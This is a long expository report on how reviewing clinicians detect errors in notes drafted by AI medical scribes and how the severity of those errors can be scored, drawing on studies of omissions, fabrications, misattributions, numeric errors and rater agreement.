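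One way to judge an omission is to ask whether the next clinician might act differently without the fact. In the telephone consultation, the note could leave out how the patient hurt his knee. It should mention the ibuprofen, which might be contributing to the swelling, and that he is not breathless, because breathlessness with swollen ankles could point to heart failure. A doctor who knowingly cuts the story of the knee has edited the note well. If the draft omits the ibuprofen and she doesn't notice, she has missed an error, but comparing the draft with the signed note would show no edit.

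A scribe can reduce omissions by including more, but a longer draft takes more time to read, and a hurried doctor will skip more of it. O'Kane and colleagues report that in several studies where doctors spent less time on notes, the notes also got longer. Adding minor details to avoid omissions could therefore make a doctor more likely to miss a wrong dose.

### Patients as a second check

Patients who read their notes remember the visit and know their own history. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three American health systems. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note, 21.1% reported finding a mistake, and 42.3% of those patients considered the most serious mistake they found at least somewhat serious. The researchers did not check the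 patients' reports against the records, and only 21.7% of the patients they invited responded.

The published categories do not show what share of these mistakes were omissions. "Something important missing" was one of the most common complaints in an "other" category that covered 14.9% of the very serious reports, but omissions also appeared in other categories. One patient reported that the notes did not list an allergy that had caused anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction, and the researchers filed this under medications and allergies. Another had discussed having severe low blood pressure while taking the heart drug metoprolol, but the note did not mention it.

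A survey that asks about errors and omissions separately gives a better idea of how common omissions are. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care Patients*, a Swedish survey of 3,131 mental health patients, 51% had found an error in their records and 35% had found an omission. If each patient is counted once for each kind of problem, omissions made up 41% of the reports. Their share of all individual problems could be different, because a patient who found five omissions counts the same as a patient who found one. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, which covers four countries, warns that patients may report an omission as an error, or the reverse.

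Patients mentioned omissions less often when they described errors in their own words. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records. Most described incorrect information, and fewer described missing information, usually about appointments. Patients may not think of a missing fact as an error unless asked about it, but the difference may also be because these patients used a different kind of record from those in the Swedish survey.

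Of the Swedish patients who had found an omission, 57% rated their worst one as very serious, while 50% of those who had found an error rated their worst one as very important. Even so, 41% of the mental health patients who found a problem did nothing about it. Patients who read their notes at home usually see them only after the doctor has signed them.

Some doctors involve the patient earlier. Good Morning America described a Pennsylvania doctor who showed a patient the scribe's summary at the end of a 30-minute visit, while both still remembered the conversation. A patient who reads the draft then can mention the ibuprofen before the doctor signs.

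## When do invented facts, wrong sources and wrong numbers get past a reviewer?

Whether a doctor notices a fabrication, a misattribution or a numeric error depends largely on what the wrong text conflicts with. If the draft for the man with swollen ankles had begun "62-year-old man with ankle smelling", anyone who reads English would have noticed the error. A mention of his pregnancy would have read normally but contradicted the word "man". The blood pressure of 115/85 is consistent with the rest of the note and is wrong only because his monitor showed 150/85, so to catch it the doctor has to remember the call or look up the reading.

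### How well do proofreaders catch wrong words?

An error is harder to catch when it produces a real word. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, made misspellings by swapping two letters. In their first experiment, the swaps produced non-words, such as "trcak" for "track". In the second, with different readers, they produced real words, such as "trial" for "trail". Readers caught 89% of the misspellings that were non-words and 81% of those that were real words. In both experiments, they wrongly flagged no more than 4% of the correct sentences.

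A reader can reject "trcak" without understanding the sentence, but has to understand it to reject "trial" as something to run on. In eye-tracking tests, people spent about 30 milliseconds longer on correct test words than in ordinary reading when they were looking for non-words, and 113 to 155 milliseconds longer when they were looking for misplaced real words. Only the second group paid extra attention to how predictable a word was in its sentence. People seem to adjust their reading to the errors they expect, so a doctor who reads a draft mainly for typing mistakes may not check whether each correctly spelled word makes sense.

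Doctors would probably catch fewer than 81% of such errors in a note. The readers in the experiment saw one sentence at a time, knew what kind of mistake to look for and found one in a third of the sentences. They also learned after each answer whether it was right.

Besides, "trial" clashes with its sentence. If the text had sent the runners to the "road" behind the school instead of the track, no proofreader could have known it was wrong. Many errors in medical notes fit their sentences in this way, which may be why the gap between readable errors and nonsense was much larger in Zhou's dictation study than the eight percentage points between these two groups of proofreaders.

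### Absurd errors and plausible ones

AI scribes still make some absurd errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe using the scribe built into Epic, a hospital record system, at a cardiology department in Amsterdam. It turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into *plantenzorg* (Dutch for "plant care"), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". In another draft, it advised a patient who had talked about having cancer to continue chemotherapy.

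Only "plant care" makes no sense in a medical note. "No fun" could pass for a comment on the patient's mood, and a doctor who skimmed it might not realise that a drug was missing. Continuing chemotherapy is ordinary advice from a cancer specialist, so that line looks odd only because a cardiologist is about to sign it.

The cardiologists Meijer and de Jong warn that doctors easily miss AI mistakes because they do not expect them. Specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and the two found this habit unsafe with AI drafts. The proofreading results suggest how their warning could fit with the idea that absurd text stands out, though the two seem to conflict. A senior doctor who knows what juniors usually get wrong may look for those mistakes and not check whether every word makes sense. Meijer and de Jong did not count the errors they caught or missed, so their warning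 is an impression from practice.

The most absurd example in the scribe census is a patient whose name was inaudible on the recording. The scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A doctor would probably notice that at once. But Fox and colleagues also found inventions that look perfectly ordinary in a note:

| In the consultation | In the note |
| --- | --- |
| A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy |
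| The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| The clinician prescribes Cetraben, a skin moisturiser | Cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| The clinician asks whether a previous doctor explained the risks of aspirin | The clinician explained the risks at this visit |
| Nobody mentions sleep | The symptoms affect the patient's sleep |
| The clinician says that they cannot examine the patient over the telephone | A physical examination that describes the patient's rash |

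An invented examination in the note of a telephone consultation should be the easiest of these errors to catch. A doctor who remembers that the consultation was by telephone can reject the whole section without remembering what the patient said. Two of the three scribes produced such sections, in ten consultations where the transcript shows that no examination happened. Notes normally include an examination section, so its presence doesn't look suspicious. The doctor may also recognise the description of the rash, because the patient gave it, without realising that she never saw the rash herself.

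The aspirin allergy is harder to check because the patient's answer is inaudible on the recording. The doctor would have to remember what the patient said, look at the allergy list in the record or ask again. If she does none of these, the next clinician may withhold aspirin from someone who is having a heart attack.

Invented facts are also hard to disprove. *CuraView* (2026), which presents software for checking medical text against patient records, gives two examples. If the record lists aspirin 81 mg and the text lists 325 mg, the two contradict each other. But if the text mentions an appendectomy the patient never had, probably no line in the record contradicts it. A checker can only search the record, find no support and treat the statement as suspicious.

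A doctor working from memory has the same difficulty. The draft for the man with swollen ankles includes advice the doctor never gave, to seek urgent help for chest pain. She may not remember giving it, but she has probably given it to many other patients and would not expect to remember each time. An invented detail that matches a doctor's usual practice may therefore be among the hardest to reject, though nobody seems to have tested this.

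Sometimes a summary reports a decision correctly but invents the reason for it. GPT-4 and clinicians each summarised 70 simulated general practice records in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025). One GPT-4 summary said a patient's diabetes medication was increased because of "worsening control". It was increased only because the patient had tolerated a lower dose, and the blood test that would have shown worsening control had not yet been done. Doctors often increase diabetes drugs for the reason GPT-4 gave, so nothing in the summary looked wrong.

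One of the clinicians rating the summaries caught this error by comparing the summary with the full record. The clinicians who wrote summaries took a median of about seven minutes to read a record, most of a standard ten-minute appointment in British general practice. A doctor who relies on a summary to save that time will not check it against the record.

The closest we have to a measured catch rate for fabrications is the Korean result, in which five of six emergency physicians removed an invented splint and dressing. This result does not show how often doctors would catch invented advice, reasons or examinations, because a splint is a physical object that someone either applied or did not. For those other fabrications, the only evidence is the reasoning above.

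### Sentences that speech recognition invents

Some fabrications are in the transcript before the language model starts to write. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, studied Whisper, OpenAI's publicly available speech recognition model. About 1% of its transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented more text for people who paused for longer, as people with aphasia, a language disorder, often do.

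Newer versions of Whisper still invent text when there is no speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested large-v3, which people still download about 4.6 million times a month. The model wrote words for 26 of 42 recordings of background room noise and 97% of 600 music clips. An earlier study, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found that Whisper produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings, so the rate depends heavily on the audio and the method of counting.

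Whisper can invent text because one part of the model analyses the sound and another writes the words most likely to come next, given that sound. When there is no speech, the second part can still write fluent sentences. Other systems also invent text. In tests for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, versions of Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for about a quarter of the files that contained only noise.

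These percentages don't measure how often a scribe invents text in a consultation. Most of a consultation is speech, and developers can filter out silence before the audio reaches the recogniser. Of the real recordings Zolkepli searched, meetings recorded with distant microphones were probably the closest to a consulting room, and 2.9% of those clips contained an invention. The search counted only blatant failures, such as long runs of repeated words or text where a detector found no voice. It would have missed a plausible phrase added in the middle of real speech, which is the kind of invention a doctor is least likely to notice. *HALAS* (2026) confirms that recognisers also invent text when transcribing natural speech. It collects inventions that human annotators found in the output of seven recent recognisers.

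Developers can reduce these inventions, but a crude fix can make the model leave out real speech. One version of Whisper, trained partly on noise, wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise recordings, but it also recovered only 41% of the test phrases that people had actually spoken, down from 70% for the model it came from. Zolkepli got better results by adding training recordings of a voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. This reduced the number of room-noise recordings with invented words from 26 to one and raised the recovery of real phrases to 83%. The improved model still wrote words for nearly half of a separate set of real recordings without a voice.

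A sentence invented in the transcript can end up in the note. *Beyond WER* (2026) tested a scribe-like system on the same consultations with clean and noisy audio. In one consultation, a patient described a dull ache in the right ankle. With background noise, the transcript also contained "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin," so the language model could have put an invented symptom and an invented drug in the note.

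A doctor would probably question a mention of blood in the stool in a note about a sore ankle. Metformin is a common diabetes drug, so an invented mention of it is easier to accept, especially if the patient is older and takes several medicines. Both inventions are also in the transcript, so the doctor would need the audio, the patient's medication list or a clear memory of the visit to catch them.

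### Real statements with the wrong source

In a misattribution, someone did say the words, or something close to them. One note in the census recorded the maternal grandmother's cancer as the mother's. Another listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the vital signs, as if a clinician had measured it. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, was recorded as done that day when it still had to be arranged with reception. When one clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, the note listed both as prescriptions.

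The last two errors turn a plan or an option into a completed action. The note then presents the wrong kind of evidence, though it doesn't credit a statement to the wrong person. The corrected splint is a similar case. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately changed the proposal to a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded "Thumb spica applied".

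These errors can come from speaker separation, the step that splits a recording by voice and labels each stretch with a speaker. If a patient's wife says "I take sertraline" and the software labels her voice as the patient's, the transcript will show the patient taking an antidepressant. The language model can then summarise the transcript accurately and still produce a wrong note. Physicians at Davis reported that a scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Speaker separation could have caused that error, but the language model could also have confused the two people.

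Summarising can produce the same kind of error even from a perfect transcript. A note cuts a long exchange to a few words and may drop the ones that show whose illness it was or whether a test had happened yet. "We'll need to get you booked in for an ECG" becomes "ECG", so the reader can't tell whether it is a plan or a result. People also change their minds as they talk, so the model has to detect when a later sentence cancels an earlier one.

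The census provides some evidence about which step causes these errors. One of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio, so neither speech recognition nor speaker separation could have caused its errors. It still recorded the thumb spica as applied, and it produced 4 of the 32 findings in which a planned test appeared as done. The product that attributed the grandmother's cancer to the mother received audio, so either step could have caused that error.

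A doctor who remembers the visit may find a misattribution harder to catch than a fabrication. She has no memory of hearing an invented symptom, but when she reads "Thumb spica applied", she remembers mentioning a thumb spica. She also remembers that there was cancer in the family and that the patient needed an ECG. These memories are correct and seem to confirm the note, so to notice an error she has to remember a smaller detail, such as which relative had the cancer.

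The note itself sometimes contains a clue. Some notes that recorded the thumb spica contradicted their own plans, so a reader who compared the two sections could have seen that something was wrong. The home temperature appeared as 13.7°C, which is implausible for a patient at home taking their own temperature. But a doctor who noticed might correct the figure and still leave it among the clinic's measurements. If the scribe had recorded the number correctly, the note would have contained no clue that the reading came from home.

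When a scribe can read the patient's record, doctors have another source to keep track of. Meijer and de Jong give the example of a patient who mentions a "diuretic", which Epic's scribe can match to the furosemide 20 mg once daily in the record. They see this as a clear advantage, and it usually will be, because patients often do not know their doses. But the dose comes from the record, not the consultation, so if the patient has since changed it or stopped taking the drug, the new note could present the old prescription as if the patient had just confirmed it.

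No one seems to have measured how often reviewers catch misattributions. Neither the physicians' reports at Davis nor the census shows how many a doctor would miss. The census is also poor evidence of how common each type is, since all 11 findings about the thumb spica came from one consultation, as did all 18 in the group that includes the grandmother's cancer. The idea that doctors miss many misattributions is only an inference from how these errors read, though a reasonable one.

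### Numbers that look normal

A wrong number is often harder to notice than a wrong word because many different numbers can fit the same sentence. Suppose software hears "seventeen" as "seventy". If the number is an adult's breathing rate, any doctor will see that 70 breaths a minute is wrong. But if it is a daily insulin dose, some patients take 17 units and others take 70, so the doctor can catch the error only if she knows this patient's dose.

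The table shows some wrong figures from actual scribes. The 160 mg strength comes from the smart-glasses experiment by Menz and colleagues, and the others come from the census.

| Correct information | In the note | Clue on the page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HbA1c of about 7.7% | 7.0% | None |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times daily | None |
| A tablet strength of 145 mg | 160 mg | None, unless the reader knows which strength the patient takes |
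| Symptoms that began "last December" | December 2025 | The year does not fit the patient's stated age |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Both values are common in people with diabetes, but 7.0% is also a common treatment target. The wrong figure therefore suggests that the patient's treatment is working, so the doctor has no reason to check it.

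Errors that make an abnormal value look normal may be more likely to get past a reviewer than errors that make a normal value look abnormal. If a draft turns a normal blood pressure into a dangerously high one, the doctor will probably check it before changing the treatment. If it turns 150/85 into 115/85, she has no reason to act and may not check it. The same would be true of a potassium level or a heart rate. A study could test this by planting equal numbers of both kinds of error, but no published study of scribe notes seems to have done so.

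The paracetamol error is different because both figures in the note are correct. The tablets were 500 mg and the patient could take them four times a day, but the scribe dropped the word "two", which halved the dose. A clinician who remembers saying "500" and "four times a day" will find both in the note. The clinician had also told the patient "that's the full dose", but a reader would have to remember that remark and know that 500 mg is only half the full dose.

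The scribe added a year that the consultation never gave and that was inconsistent with the patient's age. A reader could notice the inconsistency only by doing some arithmetic, which few doctors are likely to do while reading. In other notes, a scribe turned "yesterday" into a calendar date, which is harmless if the calculation uses the date of the visit. In the census, the scribe used the day the researchers played the recording instead.

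Better input does not necessarily remove wrong values. When Menz and colleagues gave their scribe video as well as audio, omissions almost disappeared, but errors of commission fell only from 52 to 36, a difference that could have been due to chance. Nine of the 36 were wrong dates of birth. A wrong date of birth almost never looks wrong by itself, but a doctor or a computer can check it against the patient's record.

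Making notes tidier may not help either. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a system that writes notes directly from recorded conversations. Rules that limited what the model could write almost eliminated badly structured notes and repeated text, which a reader can see at a glance, but did not make the facts more reliable. Numbers without support in the conversation, which a reader has to check to find, remained a major problem. A reviewer might reasonably trust these tidier notes more. The full system, which included further training, produced fewer unsupported numbers.

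Nobody seems to have measured how many of the wrong numbers in scribe notes doctors catch, and Zhou's dictation study had too few numeric errors to give a reliable rate.

### How well do people check figures against a source?

Better evidence comes from data entry, where people check typed figures against paper forms. *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) randomly assigned 195 students to three methods of entering data from 30 forms. One group typed the data once, another typed it once and then checked it by eye against the forms, and the third used double entry, in which a person types everything twice and the computer highlights any differences. The students who checked by eye left about 31 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who typed the data once without checking.

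In a smaller experiment, *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) gave 38 students 20 forms with a total of 680 entries, along with a spreadsheet of those entries in which the researchers had planted mistakes. One of the checking methods was to look at the screen while another person read the form aloud.

| Method | Students | Average errors left in 680 entries |
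| --- | --- | --- |
| Double entry | 19 | 0.47 |
| Reading aloud with a partner | 7 | 1.14 |
| Checking by eye | 12 | 12.42 |

Based on the averages, checking by eye left about 26 times as many errors as double entry, though the abstract gives the ratio as 14. Only the difference between those two methods was statistically significant. The report does not give the number of planted errors, so we can't calculate what share the students caught. Even after the worst method, more than 98% of the entries were correct. Accuracy that high can make a checking method look good even when it misses most of the mistakes.

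The students who checked by eye had to look back and forth between the paper and the screen and notice each difference themselves. With double entry, the computer found the differences. Reading aloud also made the task easier, because students could listen to one version while looking at the other.

In a larger study, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), 412 students looked for planted errors. Double entry was again the most accurate method, though it was slow. Reading the data aloud alone was faster but helped less, and it beat checking by eye for only one type of data.

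We cannot use these experiments to estimate how often doctors catch errors. The students lacked the medical knowledge that might have made a wrong figure look odd, and nobody's health depended on their answers. But they had the correct figures in front of them and nothing else to do. A doctor checking a draft from memory has a harder task, and even one with the transcript open would be checking by eye.

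Double entry works because a computer compares two separate copies of each figure. A clinic already has a second copy of some figures. When the doctor cuts the man's amlodipine to 5 mg, she enters the new dose in the prescribing system, so software could flag a note that says 10 mg. His home blood pressure has no second copy unless she writes it down during the call.

Someone still has to decide which of two conflicting figures is right. When students in the 2019 experiment made mistakes with double entry, they had made the two typed versions match each other but not the paper form, and sometimes they introduced new errors. A doctor who sees that the note and the prescription disagree could make the same mistake by changing whichever one is easier to edit.

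## How should the severity of an error be scored?

A catch rate gives every error the same weight. A reviewer who corrects nine misspelt surnames and misses one tenfold insulin overdose has caught 90% of the errors, but a reviewer who caught only the overdose would have been safer for the patient. Auditors therefore also need to score severity, meaning how much harm an error could do if left uncorrected. Few researchers have tried to do this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed possible harm to patients.

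### Four scales for errors in notes

Researchers who have graded errors in notes have put different questions to their raters.

| Study | Question for the rater | Possible grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Could the error plausibly change how someone interprets the note, and so affect care, billing or a lawsuit? | Yes or no |
| Asgari and colleagues | Could it change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected it? | Major or minor |
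| Fox and colleagues | Would a clinician act differently because of it, or would the patient lose a safeguard? If neither, does it weaken the record? | Critical, supporting or peripheral |
| Taylor and colleagues | How much risk does it pose if nobody corrects it? | 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent) |

Asking only whether an error is clinically significant is quick, but the answers don't show which significant errors are worse. In one of Zhou's raw transcripts, Rapamune, a drug that prevents organ rejection, became verapamil, a heart drug. Under the study's definition, that error and a mistake that affects only the bill are both clinically significant.

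The physicians in Taylor's study rated drafts of their own notes using six grades. The table shows how they rated the three main kinds of error.

| Severity | Omissions | Fabrications | Wrongly included or misattributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Share rated 3 or higher | 30% | 56% | 42% |
| Share rated 4 or 5 | 11% | 22% | 15% |

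In the Davis study, omissions were the most common error, but physicians rated a larger share of the fabrications as serious. Nine fabrications and seven omissions scored 4 or 5. Asgari's doctors also graded a larger share of fabrications as major, 44% compared with 16.7% of omissions. However, omissions were so much more common in their notes that major omissions outnumbered major fabrications, 286 to 84.

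Some of the Davis ratings are hard to reconcile. One physician gave a 5 to a draft that wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, while a wrong dose in another patient's plan got a 4. An error that put a spouse's anxiety medication in the patient's note got only a 2. The physicians knew the patients and may have had good reasons, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were subjective and that other hospitals would have to calibrate the scale themselves.

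The scale also seems to have lowered the error count by excluding fabrications that physicians considered harmless. One physician gave a score of 0 to substance abuse advice that the scribe had invented. The published results combine scores of 0 with "no concerns", and the 41 fabrications counted are exactly those that scored 1 or more.

Fox and colleagues left less to the rater's judgement. Under their written rubric, a grader applies four tests in order:

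1. If a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, would plausibly do something different because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, such as a missing allergy, it is also critical.
3. If it materially weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one. The rubric also lists examples of each grade, which can allow the grader to score an error without applying the tests.

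In the fictional telephone consultation, the missing ibuprofen is critical because a doctor who knew about it might stop it before changing the blood-pressure drugs again. The reading of 115/85 is critical for a similar reason. The "examination" of the ankles is critical because the rubric lists invented examinations in remote consultations among its examples of critical errors, even though the patient's ankles probably were swollen. How to grade the advice about chest pain is more debatable, but a later doctor might wrongly assume that the patient knows when to seek urgent help. The rubric would therefore give at least three of the four errors the same grade, without ranking them.

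The census had the same problem on a larger scale. Of 617 graded findings, 476 were critical, 140 supporting and one peripheral. Fox and colleagues caution that earlier stages had filtered out most minor errors, so these proportions do not describe scribe errors in general. The grades also differ from the AI reviewers' importance ratings of the same findings. The reviewers rated only 2 of 44 invented dates as highly important, while 12 were critical under the rubric. Invented advice was graded much more severely than at Davis, with 15 of the 20 findings in a group of made-up counselling and symptom denials graded critical.

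### Risk matrices

Health services usually combine severity with likelihood. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* is a standard for showing that health software is clinically safe. The grade in the NHS severity classes depends on how many patients are affected as well as on the injury.

| Harm | To one patient | To several patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without expected short-term recovery | Major | Catastrophic |
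| Severe injury with expected short-term recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |

Two lower classes, Significant and Minor, cover lesser harm. The safety report for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which concerns referrals from the NHS urgent-care line, defines five categories of likelihood:

| Likelihood | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Very high | Sure to happen, or very likely to |
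| High | Likely to happen more often than not, though not certain |
| Medium | Possible |
| Low | Can happen, but nearly always doesn't |
| Very low | Little or no chance of happening |

Ireland's health service, the HSE, rates impact as negligible, minor, moderate, major or extreme. It defines some grades by time; minor harm, for example, means up to 72 hours of extra hospital treatment or absence from work. These definitions are easy to apply to an injury that has already happened, but someone grading a draft note has to imagine the injury it could cause.

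A matrix suits a recurring fault better than a single mistake. One wrong note normally affects one patient, so even an error that could kill would be rated Major on the NHS scale. A scribe that regularly omits diagnoses affects many patients, so its fault could be rated Catastrophic. The likelihood category also depends on whether the assessor considers one visit or a whole hospital. An error that occurs in one note in 10,000 has a negligible chance of affecting any given patient, but it would occur about 100 times a year in a hospital that drafts a million notes annually.

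### How far do raters agree?

Raters can often give the same grade without sharing a standard. Fox and colleagues had two AI models, successive generations of one family, grade the importance of 171 details that a scribe could easily get wrong. Without a rubric, the models gave the same grade 66% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened even if each model had assigned its grades at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

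**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned grades at random, in the same proportions as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two models it was 0.18. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement, which the models only slightly exceeded. One model was also consistently stricter, grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded supporting.

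With the written rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. The rubric may not account for all of the improvement, because the models and the details also changed. A rerun of the original, harder comparison gave a kappa between 0.50 and 0.56, still well above the earlier 0.18.

The rubric also changed the grades. One model graded 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric, while the same model family had graded 51% of them as critical without it. Kappa cannot show which figure is more accurate, because raters who make the same mistake still agree.

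High raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. The two physicians in Zhou's dictation study agreed on 85.7% of their judgements about clinical significance, but only about 6% of the errors were clinically significant. Two physicians who each said yes to a random 6% would agree 89% of the time, nearly always because both said no. The paper does not include a kappa, so the 85.7% is weak evidence that the physicians agreed on which errors mattered.

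Two clinicians also graded samples of the census findings with the rubric. Their grades matched the existing ones on 25 of 32 findings and never differed by more than one grade. One clinician's disagreements were all higher grades (4 of 20 findings), and the other's were all lower (3 of 12). Kappa can't be calculated between the two clinicians because they graded different findings.

The clinicians matched 78% of the grades, but a rater who answered "critical" every time would have done about as well, because 77% of all the census findings were critical. A sample that included all three grades was a better test. The physician who wrote the rubric matched the models on 14 of the 20 facts in that sample, with a kappa of 0.63 when near misses received partial credit. The physician agreed with only three of the models' seven critical grades.

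Severity grades are reliable enough to separate serious errors from trivial ones, but a small difference between two products could be due to the raters rather than the products. Disagreement over whether something is an error at all is a separate source of uncertainty.

### Should the score include how hard an error is to detect?

The four scales for notes score an error by what could happen if nobody corrected it, regardless of how easy it is to spot. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) included detectability. One speaker read 100 surgical case reports aloud, and eight speech recognition systems transcribed the recordings. Two reviewers counted an error as clinically significant only if it changed the meaning in a way that was not obvious on the page and could affect the patient's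 care. They then graded the potential harm as low, moderate, severe or death.

Depending on the system, between 30% and 68% of transcripts contained at least one clinically significant error. Of the 849 such errors, 53 were in the top two levels of harm. Errors in drugs or doses made up 13% of the clinically significant errors but 40% of the 53. One system changed 300 mg of aspirin to 75 mg, and doctors use both doses, for different purposes. The reviewers reached a kappa of 0.92 on whether an error was clinically significant. They could compare each transcript with the exact words of the report, which probably made agreement easier than it is for a summarised note.

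Reviewers don't always correct obvious errors, which weakens the case for leaving them out of a severity score. The doctors in Zhou's dictation study left 12 of 31 nonsense phrases in the notes they signed. Inconspicuous errors also vary in how hard they are to catch. For example, a doctor who has the prescription open can check the aspirin dose against it.

In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that hospitals also use, a team lists the ways a process can fail and rates each one for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, then addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

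The standard objection to multiplying the ratings is that they are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. An error's priority can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. Suppose one error scores 3 for severity, 2 for frequency and 5 for detection, which multiply to 30. Another scores 2, 4 and 5, which multiply to 40, so it takes priority. If the team had labelled its three lowest grades of severity 1, 2 and 6 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the grades would be in the same order, but the first error would score 60 and overtake the second.

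Summing ordinal grades causes a similar problem. Taylor and colleagues gave each note up to one point for each of four kinds of problem and deducted 0.2 points per grade of severity. A note with a single error of the highest severity, which could do serious and imminent harm, therefore scores 3.0 out of 4, higher than the 2.8 for a note with three different kinds of error, each rated only 2.

An alternative is to estimate the harm that remains after review:

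**Expected residual harm = errors per 100 notes × (1 − catch rate) × harm weight**

Researchers can measure the first two terms, but the weight is a judgement. Weights have to reflect ratios, so an error with a weight of 10 must be ten times as bad as one with a weight of 1. One way to set them is to ask clinicians how many errors of one kind they would accept to prevent one error of another kind.

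The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per 100 draft notes | 5 | 10 |
| Harm weight | 10 | 3 |
| Expected harm before review | 50 | 30 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Expected harm after review | 5 | 21 |

Type A does more harm than type B in unreviewed notes, so a vendor should remove type A from those notes first. After review, type B does about four times as much harm as type A, so a hospital that relies on its doctors to check every note should worry more about type B.

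With the other figures in the calculation fixed, type A errors would become the priority again if reviewers caught fewer than 58% of them, or if each one were more than 14 times as harmful as a type B error. Two clinicians who disagree about whether a type A error is three or five times as harmful would therefore still choose the same priority.

A single catch rate for each type of error can still mislead, because reviewers may be better at catching the worst errors. Suppose a batch has two severe errors with a weight of 10 each and eight mild ones with a weight of 1 each, and reviewers catch five of the ten. If they catch both severe errors and three mild ones, the missed errors have a total weight of 5. If they catch five mild ones and no severe ones, the total is 23. The doctors in Zhou's study removed 49% of the clinically significant errors but only 29% of all errors, so in at least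 one setting reviewers did catch more of the serious errors. Researchers should measure catch rates separately for each grade of severity.

Severity is easier to score if the grade doesn't include detectability. How hard an error is to catch depends on the reviewer's workload and on whether the transcript is still available, while the harm from a wrong insulin dose does not. If a hospital starts keeping transcripts for longer, it can update the catch rates without changing the severity grades. Separate figures also prevent double counting, which happens when an auditor gives an error in a signed note extra points for being hard to catch, even though it has already got past the reviewer.

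Nobody can yet complete the calculation for AI scribes, because there are no reliable catch rates by type of error. These rates can change which type is the larger problem. In the Davis results, the drafts had nine serious fabrications and seven serious omissions. If reviewers caught half of the fabrications but fewer than about 36% of the omissions, serious omissions would outnumber serious fabrications in the signed notes.

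### When later notes repeat the error

The formula counts each error once, when the doctor signs the note. But clinicians copy text from old notes, and AI models now summarise them, so one error can reappear in documents that other people rely on.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with the records of 300 hospital admissions from before AI scribes existed. They focused on possible diagnoses that the record doesn't support. For example, if a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has returned, the doctor may write that this is unlikely only to address the question, and a model may treat it as a diagnosis the doctor is seriously considering.

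An AI model rewrote a passage in each record without changing its meaning, then made a second version that also mentioned an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility. Other models summarised the hospital stay from each version. The researchers counted the diagnosis as passed on if it appeared in the summary of the second version but not in the summary of the first.

The main model repeated 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across the five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The two models that scored highest for accuracy on the original records repeated the most added diagnoses, perhaps because a thorough summary includes more of the record, including its errors.

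The summaries almost always still described the diagnosis as possible, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed, but a diagnosis described as possible can still be harmful. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 had been passed on, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers deliberately chose the pairs so that half contained a diagnosis that had been passed on, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often diagnoses are passed on.

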